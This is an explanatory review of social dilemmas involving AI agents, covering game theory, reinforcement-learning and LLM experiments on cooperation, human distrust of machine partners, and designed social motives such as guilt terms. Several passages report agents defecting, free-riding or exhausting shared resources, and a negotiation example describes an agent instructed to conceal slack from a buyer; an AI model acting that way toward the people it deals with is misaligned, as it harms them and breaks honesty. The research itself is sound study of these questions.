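# Social dilemmas between people and AI agents: cooperation, motives and distrust of black-box partners

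## What is a social dilemma, and what changes when a player is a machine?

A social dilemma is a situation in which each party has a reason to act selfishly, although everyone would do better if everyone cooperated. Du, Leibo and colleagues call this a tension between individual and collective rationality in *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning* (2023). Flatmates who share a kitchen face such a dilemma, as do countries that share an atmosphere. Game theorists have studied these situations since about 1950, mostly among people, firms and governments. Some of the parties are now AI agents, which are programs that choose actions to pursue a goal. Many of them run on a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. They already work as negotiators, financial advisers and customer-service staff (Anwar and Georgalos, *Playing Against the Machine*, 2026).

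### The prisoner's dilemma

The best-known social dilemma, the prisoner's dilemma, dates from early 1950, when Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the Rand Corporation, an American research institute, persuaded two colleagues to play the same game a hundred times in a row. Albert Tucker later added the story, in which police hold two accomplices in separate cells and each can confess or stay silent. Each prisoner does better by confessing, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both confess than if both stay silent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) gives an everyday example with the same structure. Bill and Rose each prefer the other's cap to their own, but each would most like to have both, so a swap that both want may never happen.

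Theorists reduce the story to four payoffs. A player cooperates by choosing the action that serves the joint outcome (staying silent, handing over the cap) and defects by choosing the action that serves only themselves. If both cooperate, each gets R, the reward. If both defect, each gets P, the punishment. If only one defects, the defector gets T, the temptation, and the cooperator gets S, the sucker's payoff. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when T > R > P > S. Many authors also require that 2R > T + S, because otherwise two players could match or beat steady cooperation by taking turns exploiting each other.

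Anwar and Georgalos had people play this game for money against a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-5.2, with payoffs taken from an earlier experiment on human pairs. Their numbers make a convenient reference game:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | 30 each | you 0, partner 37 |
| **You defect** | you 37, partner 0 | 17 each |

Defecting earns you 37 points instead of 30 if your partner cooperates, and 17 instead of 0 if your partner defects. A player who cares only about their own points therefore defects whatever they expect their partner to do, and two such players earn 34 points between them instead of the 60 they would have earned by cooperating. But according to *The stability of conditional cooperation*, experiments on games like this repeatedly find that people cooperate more than purely selfish players would, and that their cooperation declines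 over anonymous repetitions but rarely disappears.

### Greed, fear and the neighbouring games

The payoffs in that table give a player two separate reasons to defect. *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) defines greed as T − R, the gain from exploiting a cooperator, and fear as P − S, the loss a player avoids by not cooperating with a defector. In the reference game, greed is worth 7 points and fear 17. Both terms describe differences between payoffs and imply nothing about anyone's feelings, as *Greed and Fear in Network Reciprocity* states explicitly. Either one is enough to create a dilemma under the conditions listed in *Fairness over Equality* (2026). The games researchers use differ in whether they include greed, fear or both.

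In the **stag hunt**, the only motive for defecting is fear. Two hunters can catch a stag together, or either can catch a hare alone. An everyday case is a joint grant application that fails unless both colleagues spend their weekend on it. Nobody gains by letting down a partner who turns up (R is the highest payoff), but someone who turns up alone wastes two days. With payoffs of 4 for a shared stag, 3 for a hare and 0 for waiting alone, a hunter should go for the stag only if there is more than a three in four chance that the partner will too.

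In **chicken**, which biologists call the snowdrift game, players still have greed as a reason to defect, but not fear. Two drivers approach a single-lane bridge from opposite ends. Each would like to go first while the other waits, but the worst outcome is for both to drive on, so a driver who expects the other to go does better by waiting. Mutual defection now has the lowest payoff, and the order is T > R > S > P.

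The **trust game** separates the two temptations, fear and greed, by giving one to each player. For example, a buyer pays for a used car before the seller hands over the title. In the laboratory version, the first player may send money, the experimenter triples it, and the second player decides how much to return. The first player's only reason to hold back is fear of getting too little in return. The second player already has the money, so only greed can explain keeping all of it.

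A **public goods game** extends the prisoner's dilemma to a group, and greed and fear are both still reasons not to cooperate. Clean air is the standard example, because people who pay nothing towards it breathe it too. Suppose five players have 10 points each, and whatever they put into a common pot is tripled and shared equally among all five. A player who contributes 10 gets only 6 back from that contribution. If all five contribute everything, they end with 30 each, and if none do, they keep their 10. A free-rider among four contributors ends with 34, and a player who contributes alone ends with 6.

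### Why repetition helps

A player who will meet the same partner again has something to lose by defecting. Let δ be the chance that another round follows the present one, and suppose the partner plays **grim trigger**: cooperate until the other player defects once, then defect for ever. John Nash described this strategy in his comments on a draft of Flood's report. Against it, cooperating in every round brings an expected total of

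R + δR + δ²R + … = R / (1 − δ).

Defecting at once brings T in the first round and P in every round after that:

T + δP / (1 − δ).

Cooperation pays at least as well when R / (1 − δ) ≥ T + δP / (1 − δ). Multiplying through by 1 − δ and rearranging gives

δ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P).

In the reference game, the lowest chance of another round that can sustain cooperation is 7/20, or 0.35. It is this low because defecting gains 7 points now but loses 13 in each later round. Anwar and Georgalos set this chance, δ, at 0.8, which makes a game five rounds long on average. With a grim-trigger partner, a player who always cooperates can then expect 150 points, and one who defects from the start can expect 105.

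The uncertainty about the ending matters. If both players know which round is the last, they have no future to protect in it and should defect there. That leaves the second-to-last round with no future to protect either, and the reasoning runs back to the start. (In practice people cooperate in long games of known length too, until the final few rounds.)

Repetition makes cooperation possible but not certain. Two players who always defect are also in equilibrium, since neither gains by being the only one to change. So a selfish player has to guess what the partner will do, which is unnecessary in a single round. Suppose δ = 0.8 and the partner either plays grim trigger or always defects. Playing grim trigger then earns more than constant defection if the chance that the partner is playing it exceeds 17/62, about 27 percent. A selfish player who thinks the chance is lower will defect, which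 ends cooperation even if both players would have preferred it.

Grim trigger never forgives a defection, but the milder **tit-for-tat** cooperates first and then copies its partner's last move. It won both of the computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod organised around 1980, the second in a field of 63 entries. In a close re-run some twenty years later it came fourteenth out of fifty, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that a strategy's success depends on which other strategies are present. *Disentangling trust from cooperation* (Perret, Han and colleagues, 2025) also shows that one mistaken defection between two tit-for-tat players ends their mutual cooperation. In the reference game, the two players would then alternate between payoffs of 37 and 0, averaging 18.5 each instead of 30.

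**Unconditional cooperation** continues after any number of accidents, but for the same reason it offers no protection against exploitation. A partner who recognises it can take 37 points every round. This weakness matters for a machine built to be agreeable.

### What a machine partner alters

Replacing a human player with a machine leaves the equilibria unchanged if the payoffs stay the same, as Anwar and Georgalos note, and standard theory doesn't predict in which direction people's behaviour should change. But the theory takes the payoffs as given, and when one player is a machine, it is not obvious that they describe what the players stand to gain or lose.

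In their experiment, a point was worth £0.08 to a participant, but a language model has nothing to spend that money on. Someone who cooperates partly out of goodwill towards the partner therefore loses that reason, unless a person or company collects the machine's winnings. The threat in grim trigger deters only a partner whose choices respond to losing 13 points a round, and whether a program's choices respond to that loss depends on the goal its builders gave it.

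People also can't read a machine's face or count on it to feel guilty. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner, 2026) distinguishes responding to what a partner does from feeling obliged to return it, two things that usually occur together between people. A person playing with a chatbot that follows tit-for-tat perfectly can adjust to its moves without feeling that they owe it anything.

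A human negotiator is one party, but a company can run the same program in ten thousand conversations at once, with or without a shared memory. Anwar and Georgalos reset their chatbot before each of the seven games a participant played, so nobody could build a reputation with it from one game to the next. Copies of a program may also play each other. If two players are so alike that they make the same move with probability *r*, cooperating has an expected payoff of 30*r* and defecting one of 37 − 20*r*, so cooperating has the higher expected payoff when *r* exceeds 0.74. Such similarity is far-fetched between people but ordinary between deployed copies of the same software. Philosophers have argued for decades over whether it is a good reason to cooperate, because neither player's choice causes the other's.

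The last difference is that the other party cannot inspect the process behind the machine's decision, which is what people usually mean when they call AI a black box. But Perret and colleagues observe that nobody can read the internal states of current LLM agents in an interpretable way, and that the same is true of humans. Simple programs can be easier to inspect than any person. For example, the philosopher Peter Danielson designed players for the prisoner's dilemma whose code other players could read and run before choosing a move.

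### Three kinds of opacity

"Black box" covers several kinds of ignorance, and a negotiation over a delivery date shows how they differ. A shop's buyer is emailing someone called Sam at a furniture supplier. Each side has some slack in its schedule. If both are candid about it, they can agree on a date that suits them both, but each is tempted to hide its slack so that the other side adjusts instead.

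The buyer may not know whether Sam is an employee or an AI agent. This is identity opacity, and one line at the end of the email would remove it.

Suppose the line is there and Sam is an AI. The buyer still doesn't know how Sam arrived at 14 March. It may have consulted the factory's production plan or produced a date like those in similar emails. This is process opacity, which is what people usually mean by "black box".

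Motive opacity means not knowing what the agent is trying to achieve, or for whom. The supplier may have instructed Sam to offer the earliest feasible date, to add two weeks to everything, or to keep the early slots free for a larger customer. A full technical account of the model would not show which instruction Sam received, because the same model can follow any of them. A buyer who has seen the instructions knows the motive but may understand nothing about the computation.

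Telling participants that their partner is an AI therefore removes one kind of opacity, but it may also make them think about the other two for the first time.

### Distrust, exploitation and reliance

Research on "trust in AI" often treats three attitudes with different causes as one. Two of these are distrust, which in a social dilemma means expecting the partner to defect, and exploitation, which means defecting on a partner whom one expects to cooperate. The experimenter records a defection in both cases, but in the reference game the distrustful player is avoiding a loss of 17 points and the exploiter is gaining an extra 7. There is evidence for both. Karpus, Krüger and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithm exploitation*, found that people took advantage of AI partners whom they expected to be as cooperative as humans. In a later experiment that PsyPost described in *Knowing an AI is involved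 ruins human trust in social games* (2026), participants expected ChatGPT to be self-serving and played defensively.

Researchers can tell the attitudes apart by asking participants, before they choose, what they expect the partner to do, or by picking a game that contains only one of the temptations. Someone who abandons a machine in a stag hunt cannot be doing it for gain, and a second player who keeps a machine's money in a trust game cannot be doing it from fear. In LMU Munich's *Humans are ready to take advantage of benevolent AI*, Ophelia Deroy, senior author of *Algorithm exploitation*, worried that drivers may never let a self-driving car into traffic once they are sure it will always give way. Chicken is the laboratory game closest to this situation.

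Cooperation is also a poor measure of trust because trust is only one of its causes, as Perret and colleagues argue. They propose measuring trust by how little a player checks on the partner. In their model, checking whether the partner really cooperated lowers the player's payoff. A trusting player starts with tit-for-tat and checks every round. Once the partner's cooperative moves outnumber its defections by a set margin, the player simply cooperates and checks only occasionally. Under this definition, a buyer who accepts Sam's date but calls the factory every morning is cooperating without trust.

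Relying on a machine is different from cooperating with it. Reliance means acting on a machine's advice, as a driver does with a navigation app or a doctor with a diagnostic program. Yasseri and colleagues review its known distortions: automation bias (too much confidence in automated recommendations), algorithm aversion (discounting an algorithm's advice after seeing it make a few mistakes) and algorithm appreciation (preferring an algorithm's judgement to a person's, mostly in analytical tasks). The person taking advice has to judge whether the machine is right. They don't have to decide whether to return a favour, and the machine need not gain or lose anything by their decision. Someone can follow a program's medical advice and still exploit the same program in a game played for points, so findings about reliance are weak evidence about cooperation.

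Several experiments have found that people cooperate less with a partner they know is a machine than with a human partner. Researchers call this gap the machine penalty. The common explanation is that people distrust machines because they cannot see how they work. That explanation is right only if the people who cooperate less expect the machine to defect, and expect this because they cannot see how it works.

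## Do AI agents cooperate with one another?

Some people expect machines to defect, and one way to test this is to watch AI agents play only each other. Most of the evidence comes from agents that learn a game from scratch by reinforcement learning, and from LLM agents, which read a description of the game and reply with a move.

In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions and receives a numerical reward after each one. Over many attempts, it shifts towards the actions that have brought the most reward in the long run.

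### Games in which cooperation takes time

In the prisoner's dilemma, a player cooperates by picking one of two options. Flatmates who keep a kitchen clean cooperate through many small acts, and one lazy evening doesn't make anyone a defector. In 2017, Joel Leibo and colleagues studied games with this structure, called **sequential social dilemmas**, in which agents act in a simulated world over many steps. In these games, "cooperative" and "selfish" describe an agent's **policy**, its whole rule for choosing what to do next based on what it observes.

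*OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) defines a social dilemma by comparing the average rewards that policies earn in a group. Agents must do better when all cooperate than when all defect, and a cooperator must do better among cooperators than among defectors. Defecting must also bring a higher reward than cooperating when few others cooperate (fear), when many others do (greed), or both.

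Researchers have repeatedly used two of these games. In **Cleanup**, agents move around a map that contains a river and an orchard, and an agent earns a reward only when it picks an apple. Waste collects in the river, and apples grow only while the river is clean enough, so some agent has to leave the orchard to clear the waste. That agent earns nothing while cleaning, and the new apples go to whoever is in the orchard. This makes Cleanup a public goods game in which agents contribute time.

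In **Harvest**, agents pick apples, which grow back only if other apples remain nearby, and grow back faster the more there are. An agent that leaves the last few apples on a patch preserves it for everybody, but another agent can eat them, and a bare patch never grows back.

### Why selfish learners drift into defection

Suppose two learners play the reference game in single rounds, remember nothing and count only their own points. If a learner's partner cooperates with probability *p*, cooperating earns 30*p* points on average, and defecting earns 37*p* + 17(1 − *p*), or 17 + 20*p*. Defecting always earns more, by 17 − 10*p* points, so each learner's experience favours defecting, and more strongly the more its partner defects. If both switched from defecting to cooperating, each would earn 30 points instead of 17, but a learner that varies only its own moves rarely gets to compare these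 outcomes.

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites studies going back to 1996 as evidence that independent learners tend to settle on defection. Cooperation is even harder to learn in the game Cleanup, because the apples appear some time after the cleaning and mostly reward other agents.

### Q-learning agents compared with people

Learners that remember the last round and keep the same partner can cooperate, since each can base its move on what the other did. In *Algorithmic Cooperation*, Kasberger, Martin and colleagues (2026) tested how often such learners cooperate and compared them with people in the same games.

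Their agents used Q-learning, one of the simplest forms of reinforcement learning. Such an agent keeps a table of estimates. With a memory of one round, the table has four rows, one for each possible outcome of the previous round, and two columns, one for cooperating and one for defecting. Each cell holds an estimate of the total points that will follow from making that move in that situation. After every round, the agent updates the cell it has just used:

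new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (payoff + δ × best estimate for the next situation)

α is the learning rate, 0.15 in the main runs, and δ is the weight on the future, which plays the same role as the chance of another round. Suppose δ is 0.8 in the reference game and the agent's estimate for cooperating after mutual cooperation is 100, the higher of the two in its row. If both players cooperate again, the new estimate is 0.85 × 100 + 0.15 × (30 + 0.8 × 100), or 101.5. With continued cooperation, the estimate rises towards 150, the total that steady cooperation brings. The agent usually makes the move with the higher estimate, but with a probability that shrinks over time, it picks at random to learn what the other move brings.

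Kasberger and colleagues fixed the payoffs at 50 for a lone defector, 25 for mutual defection and 12 for a lone cooperator. They combined three rewards for mutual cooperation (32, 40 and 48) with four values of δ (0.5, 0.75, 0.9 and 0.95) to make twelve games. In each game, 1,000 new pairs of agents trained until neither agent's strategy had changed for 100 million rounds, or until a billion rounds had passed. Each pair then played another 1,000 rounds without learning. The researchers took human data from earlier laboratory experiments and from new sessions they ran with 240 participants in Düsseldorf and Potsdam.

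People cooperated more than the algorithms in all twelve games, and the difference was statistically significant in eight. The gap was largest with a reward of 40 and δ at 0.75, where people cooperated in about 60 percent of rounds and the algorithms in fewer than 1 percent. Yet cooperation was sustainable in that game, since grim trigger requires a δ of only (50 − 40) / (50 − 25), or 0.4. The algorithms did respond to incentives, with their cooperation rate rising from zero in the least favourable games to 66 percent with a reward of 48 and δ at 0.9, where people reached 89 percent.

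The comparison with people depends partly on how the researchers set up the algorithms. When the agents explored fifty times as much, their cooperation rate rose above people's by 2 to 4 percentage points in the two games with δ at 0.95 and a reward of 40 or 48, but it fell in several harder games. When agents changed partners within groups of ten, as the human participants did, their cooperation rate stayed below 10 percent in all but those two games.

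People and algorithms also cooperated by different rules. In the four games with the highest rewards and longest futures, tit-for-tat and grim trigger accounted for 83 to 95 percent of human strategies. The algorithms that kept one partner hardly ever learned grim trigger. Many learned **win-stay-lose-shift**, which cooperates if both players made the same move in the previous round and defects otherwise. Unlike tit-for-tat, this rule recovers from mistakes. If one of two players using it defects by accident, both defect in the next round and then return to cooperating. However, win-stay-lose-shift cooperates every second round with a partner that always defects. In the reference game, that partner would collect 37 points in those rounds and average 27 instead of 17.

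Other pairs learned to cooperate only if both players had defected in the previous round, an odder rule that Kasberger and colleagues call win-shift-lose-shift. Two agents with this rule alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection. The researchers attribute the rule to agents stuck in mutual defection sometimes trying cooperation at about the same time, after which the higher payoff reinforces cooperating in response to mutual defection. The rule vanished when agents changed partners in groups of ten, and grim trigger became the main cooperative strategy. A person who expects a trained algorithm to reciprocate as a human would could therefore misread it, even if it cooperates fairly often.

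### LLM agents in the prisoner's dilemma

An LLM agent usually starts the game with no practice at it. The experimenter describes the rules and payoffs in words, adds the history after each round and asks for the next move. Any tendency to cooperate has to come from the text the model learned from, further training by its developer, or the prompt.

The first studies disagreed about what that tendency was. In *Playing repeated games with large language models* (2025), Akata, Schulz and colleagues had GPT-4 and four other models of its time play ten-round games. One of GPT-4's partners was a program that defected in the first round and cooperated in the other nine. GPT-4 cooperated in the first round and defected in the other nine. The researchers describe this as unforgiving, and it was, but it also gave GPT-4 a higher score under their payoffs. It scored 90 points, and would have scored 72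 if it had forgiven the first defection, because the program never retaliated. By contrast, Fontana, Pierri and Aiello found in *Nicer Than Humans* (2024) that three early models were on the whole more cooperative than people.

The disagreement looks less surprising when more models are compared. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) tested 25 models from seven developers. Cooperation rates ranged from 1.5 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. People are near the middle of that range, cooperating about 37 percent of the time in single-round prisoner's dilemmas. The models behaved similarly in games that required coordination or strategic depth.

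The models also differed in how they played when they knew which round was last. A selfish player should always defect in the last of ten rounds, but Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated in that round 57 percent of the time. Google's Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in more than half of the games up to the ninth round and in none in the tenth. Affonso suggests that cooperation may be a goal in itself for the Claude models and a means to an end for the Gemini ones, but acknowledges that the Claude models may just not reason backward from the last round.

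Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026), in *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, asked each model 50 times what it would do in the first round and after each of the four possible outcomes of a previous round. This gave them each model's strategy directly, without observing whole games, and included its responses to outcomes that might never occur in an actual game. The options had the neutral labels L and R, and the prompt set no goal. Four of the five models always cooperated in the first round, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so 41 times out of 50. Their responses to a previous round differed. GPT-4o followed grim trigger, and Claude Sonnet 4 defected only if its partner had just exploited it.

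These games were all repeated. Recent models behave very differently in single rounds, at least when they are told to maximise their own points. Tewolde and colleagues gave six models that instruction in four dilemmas: the prisoner's dilemma, a trust game, a three-player public goods game and a game in which two sellers can undercut each other. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and a smaller Qwen model defected nearly every time. Only GPT-4o, a model from 2024, cooperated about half the time, though it cooperated in only about a fifth of its public goods games.

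The models earned much higher payoffs when they played the same partner repeatedly. On a scale where 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 the payoff when everyone cooperates, they averaged 0.07 in single rounds and 0.59 when they had a 0.8 probability of meeting the same partner again. When partners changed every round and agents saw a record of each new partner's past, the average fell to 0.32, and to 0.23 when the record also covered the partners' own earlier partners. People seem to make better use of reputations. The models were less cooperative towards a partner that had cooperated in the last round than towards one with no record.

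Tewolde and colleagues also simulated what would happen if users kept switching to whichever model scored best. The average fell to 0.02 without repetition, as the more cooperative models disappeared, but rose to 0.99 with it. Competition between models can therefore favour either cooperation or defection, depending on whether partners meet again.

### Public goods and shared resources

Cooperation is harder in groups, because no one can punish a single free-rider without also hurting the rest. Li and Shirado (2025) and Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues (2025) reported that models trained to reason step by step cooperate less and free-ride more. Tewolde and colleagues also found that such models defect, but they doubt that reasoning explains the difference, since Gemini 3 Flash with its reasoning switched off and the Qwen model defected too. They speculate that developers now train all their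 models partly on text produced by reasoning models.

The best evidence on the strongest recent models comes from Guo and colleagues, who published results for eight of them in October 2026. They used new versions of Cleanup and Harvest in which each map has hidden rules. In Cleanup, for example, agents must discover which of sixteen ordered pairs of tools remove which kinds of waste. Five copies of one model played as a team, with no way to communicate, for five trials of up to 400 steps. The rules stayed the same across trials, and the agents kept notes from one trial to the next, so they could learn.

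Claude Opus 5.5 did best in both games, ahead of GPT-6 Sol and the rest, but every team, including Claude's, eventually stripped the orchard in Harvest. In Cleanup, fewer and fewer agents did the cleaning, even though they had learned nearly everything they would learn about the tools in the first two trials. Ignorance of the rules therefore can't fully explain the failure to cooperate. Even the strongest model's agents, which wrote explicitly about the dilemma in their notes, still emptied the orchard or let others exploit them.

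Guo and colleagues also put five different models on one team. A single cooperative agent could keep the river clean enough for everyone, although this lowered its own score. It could not save the apples in Harvest, because eating fewer apples itself could not make up for what the other four ate.

Copies of the same model have an additional reason to cooperate if they expect to make the same choice. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) describes tests in which researchers told agents how similar their partners were. The effect on cooperation depended on the game and the model. In the public goods game, the hardest of those tested, Gemini cooperated at high rates once the stated similarity reached 60 percent, while Claude never cooperated. In the stag hunt, most agents cooperated even when told nothing about similarity.

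### Does cooperating show a disposition to cooperate?

Suppose an LLM agent cooperates in nine rounds out of ten. A calculating player might do that to benefit in later rounds, and a kind one because it cares about its partner. But the agent may also be producing an answer that usually follows such a prompt, largely regardless of the consequences.

Changing the chance of another round tests whether cooperation is calculated. People and Q-learning agents both cooperate more when this chance is higher. In an earlier version of *Algorithmic Cooperation*, Kasberger, Martin and colleagues (2024) had two ChatGPT agents running on GPT-3.5 play each other. The agents cooperated about as often as people do in games of medium difficulty, but neither the chance of another round nor the reward for cooperation had much effect on how often they cooperated.

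Only some later models cooperate less when the game is likely to end sooner. When Pal and colleagues raised the chance that the game would end after each round from 1 to 50 percent, Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 3.3 kept exactly the same strategies, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 became less cooperative in some situations, as theory predicts. Tewolde and colleagues varied the chance of another round between 70 and 90 percent and found no effect on cooperation between fixed partners, although that range is narrow and cooperation was sustainable throughout it.

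If an agent cooperates without regard to the future, that is evidence against calculated self-interest, but the agent could be acting from either kindness or habit. Separating the two requires a situation in which cooperating helps nobody. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) includes such a situation in a game that models climate policy. Six players hold 40 units each. In each of ten rounds, a player puts 0, 2 or 4 units into a common pool. If the pool reaches 120, everyone keeps what they have left. If it falls short, everyone loses all their savings with probability *p*.

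If the players split the target equally, each pays 20 units and keeps 20. If nobody pays, each expects to keep 40(1 − *p*), which is more than 20 whenever *p* is below one half. Groups therefore do best to pay nothing below that risk and exactly 120 above it. At zero risk, contributors lose their money without preventing anything.

Huynh and colleagues ran this game with five models that companies might deploy in large numbers, each playing in groups of six copies. Four of the five contributed about 20 units at every positive level of risk. Human groups in the original experiment responded more to the level of risk. Half of them reached the target when the risk was 90 percent, and none did when it was 10 percent. Four of the five models also contributed when the risk was zero. Caution cannot explain that, although extreme caution might explain contributing 20 units at low risk.

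The researchers then opened the prompt by stating that only the player's own final payoff mattered, and kept the same neutral wording for the rest. The table gives each agent's average total contribution under this prompt.

| | Zero risk, no goal stated | Zero risk, selfish goal | 10% risk, selfish goal | 90% risk, selfish goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18.0 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
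| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 19.9 | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.4 | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.1 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 39.8 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |

Adding one sentence about the goal removed most of the pointless contributions, except from Grok 4.20. But only GPT-5.6 Luna then contributed little at low risk and its full share at high risk. Misunderstanding the game doesn't fully explain the other models' behaviour. When the researchers asked in separate calls whether contributing or keeping the money would earn more, three of the models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, mostly answered correctly and changed their answer with the risk, but their contributions hardly changed.

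Huynh and colleagues suggest that the models may be drawn to an equal split, which is easy to work out here because 120 units divided among six players and ten rounds is 2 units per player per round, the middle option. Such a habit looks like cooperation as long as all the players share it, but it is fragile. Six copies of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite reached the target every time. When one Qwen3-235B agent replaced a Gemini agent, the group succeeded in only 11 of 30 games, mostly because Qwen stopped contributing in the last round.

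Wording has a similar influence in the prisoner's dilemma. When Pal and colleagues added "Maximize your own number of points" to their prompt, Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro defected almost constantly. When they added "Be a saint" instead, four of the five models cooperated unconditionally. Wording probably explains part of why the models that Tewolde and colleagues told to maximise their points defected, while the Claude models that Affonso tested cooperated much more, though the number of rounds also differed. Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, likewise found that agents tend to cooperate when the prompt describes several rounds and shared gains, and that most models play selfishly if the prompt explicitly tells them to.

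There is good evidence that AI agents have tendencies of their own when nobody instructs them, even if they obey an instruction to be selfish. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports a bias towards cooperation in 10 of 12 combinations of model and prompt. In Affonso's experiments, cooperation rates ranged from 1.5 to 71.5 percent, and differences between prompts cannot explain this range because all the models faced the same games. A model's developer was a better predictor of its cooperation than its size or reasoning ability, which suggests that training influences cooperation.

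But these tendencies change from one version to the next. Among OpenAI's small models, cooperation fell from 50 percent in GPT-4o Mini to 1.5 percent in GPT-5 Nano, though the larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48 percent of the time. Over four generations of Google's Flash models, cooperation rose from 8 to 57 percent. A company that updates its negotiating agent may therefore make the agent more or less cooperative without intending to.

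A high cooperation rate is therefore good evidence of how one version of a model behaves under one kind of prompt, but weak evidence that the model has a stable preference for cooperating. Even if the furniture buyer learned which model Sam runs on and looked up its record, a single line in the supplier's instructions could make that record irrelevant.

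## Can an agent be given motives of its own to cooperate?

Sam's good behaviour towards the buyer depends on its instructions, so one line in them can make it selfish. An agent that valued the buyer's interests as part of its own goals might be harder to make selfish. Researchers who try to build such agents speak of giving them **intrinsic motivation**, a term from psychology whose meaning changed when machine learning borrowed it.

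*Emergent Cooperation under Uncertain Incentive Alignment* (Orzan, Acar and colleagues, 2024) explains that in psychology, intrinsic motivation means doing something because it is enjoyable in itself, not for outside gain. A flatmate who scrubs pans because he likes it, rather than for a cut in the rent, is intrinsically motivated. In machine learning, an intrinsic reward is a number that the agent's own program computes and adds to the reward from the environment. The game Cleanup, for example, gives an agent one point for each apple it picks. If the agent's designer adds an intrinsic reward of half a point for each apple that another agent picks, the agent learns to pursue a different goal in the same game.

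It is debatable whether the agent's new motive is its own. The designer chose it, and the learning algorithm receives only the total reward, which doesn't distinguish points for the agent's own apples from points for somebody else's. Nothing in that total corresponds to enjoying the act. The agent would also learn the same behaviour if an inspector fined it by the amount that a built-in guilt term deducts.

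Like AI agents, people don't choose their first motives. They get them from evolution and upbringing, yet a parent's love for a child is still the parent's own. On this view, a motive belongs to an agent if it stays with the agent in every situation and guides its choices even without outside reward. *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) describes a test of this kind. One agent had all the apples and could press a button that sent those it had not yet eaten to another agent in a separate room. Selfish learners didn't press the button, but agents with a guilt term did, although this could only reduce the number of apples they ate.

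That doesn't show that the agents felt anything. But for someone who has to deal with a machine, whether its motive lasts matters more than where it came from. An agent that cooperates because of an inspector's fines, and keeps learning, will drift back to defecting once the inspector leaves, whereas an agent with a built-in guilt term still has its reason to cooperate.

### How much altruism is enough?

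The simplest social motive is to count the partner's points as well as one's own, with a weight *w*:

utility = own points + *w* × partner's points

At *w* = 0 the agent is selfish, and at *w* = 1 it cares about both players equally. In the reference game, its utilities are:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 30 + 30*w* | 37*w* |
| **Agent defects** | 37 | 17 + 17*w* |

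Psychologists call the original payoffs the given matrix. They call a table like this one the effective matrix, because it contains the outcomes as the player values them. *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning* (McKee, Gemp and colleagues, 2020) takes the distinction from interdependence theory, where psychologists use it to explain why people depart from game theory's predictions.

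If the agent defects on a cooperator, it gains 7 points and the partner loses 30, so a little concern for the partner is enough to prevent defection. The agent cooperates once *w* reaches 7/30, or about 0.23. Cooperating with a defector takes much more concern, with *w* at least 17/20, or 0.85, because the agent loses 17 points and the partner gains 20.

Between these two values, the agent's best move is whatever it expects its partner to do, and two such agents are playing a stag hunt. At *w* = 0.5, for example, mutual cooperation is worth 45 to each, defecting on a cooperator 37, mutual defection 25.5 and cooperating alone 18.5. The agent should cooperate only if it thinks the chance that its partner will do so is at least

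(17 − 20*w*) / (10 + 10*w*).

This comes to 85 percent at *w* = 0.3, 47 percent at 0.5 and 18 percent at 0.7. Moderate altruism removes greed as a reason to defect but leaves some of the fear, so cooperation still requires trust. If two agents each value the other's points at half their own and think the other has a 40 percent chance of cooperating, both will defect and earn 17 points instead of 30. An observer who saw only their moves would probably think they were selfish.

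Above 0.85 the agent no longer needs trust, but like any unconditional cooperator it has no defence against exploitation.

### Guilt and envy

People often seem to care less about another person's total than about how it compares with their own. In 1999 the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed a utility function for this **inequity aversion**. For player *i* in a group of *N*, with payoffs *r*, it is

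U*ᵢ* = *rᵢ* − *a*/(*N* − 1) × Σ max(*rⱼ* − *rᵢ*, 0) − *b*/(*N* − 1) × Σ max(*rᵢ* − *rⱼ*, 0),

where the sums run over all the other players. The weight *a* sets how much it hurts to be behind others, and *b* how much it hurts to be ahead. Hughes and colleagues loosely call these envy and guilt.

In the reference game, defecting on a cooperator is now worth 37 − 37*b*, so cooperating is at least as good once *b* reaches 7/37, or 0.19. Cooperating with a defector is worth −37*a*, against 17 for defecting, however much guilt the agent feels. So in a single round, unlike a strong altruist, an inequity-averse agent cooperates only if it has some trust that its partner will too. Envy raises the trust it needs, because being exploited now brings an envy penalty on top of the lower payoff.

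The formula compares payoffs that arrive together, whereas in Cleanup and Harvest the agents pick their apples at different moments. Hughes and colleagues therefore had each agent compare running scores, in which older rewards gradually fade:

running score = decay rate × previous running score + current reward

Five agents at a time could see one another's running scores and fine each other. An agent that imposed a fine lost 1 point, and the agent it fined lost 50.

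In Cleanup, guilt increased cooperation but envy didn't. When all five agents had the guilt term, two of them regularly cleaned the river, and the group collected many more apples than selfish learners did. An agent that is ahead can quickly reduce its guilt by cleaning, since that makes apples grow for the others. Envious agents can only fine the free-riders, which doesn't make cleaning more attractive.

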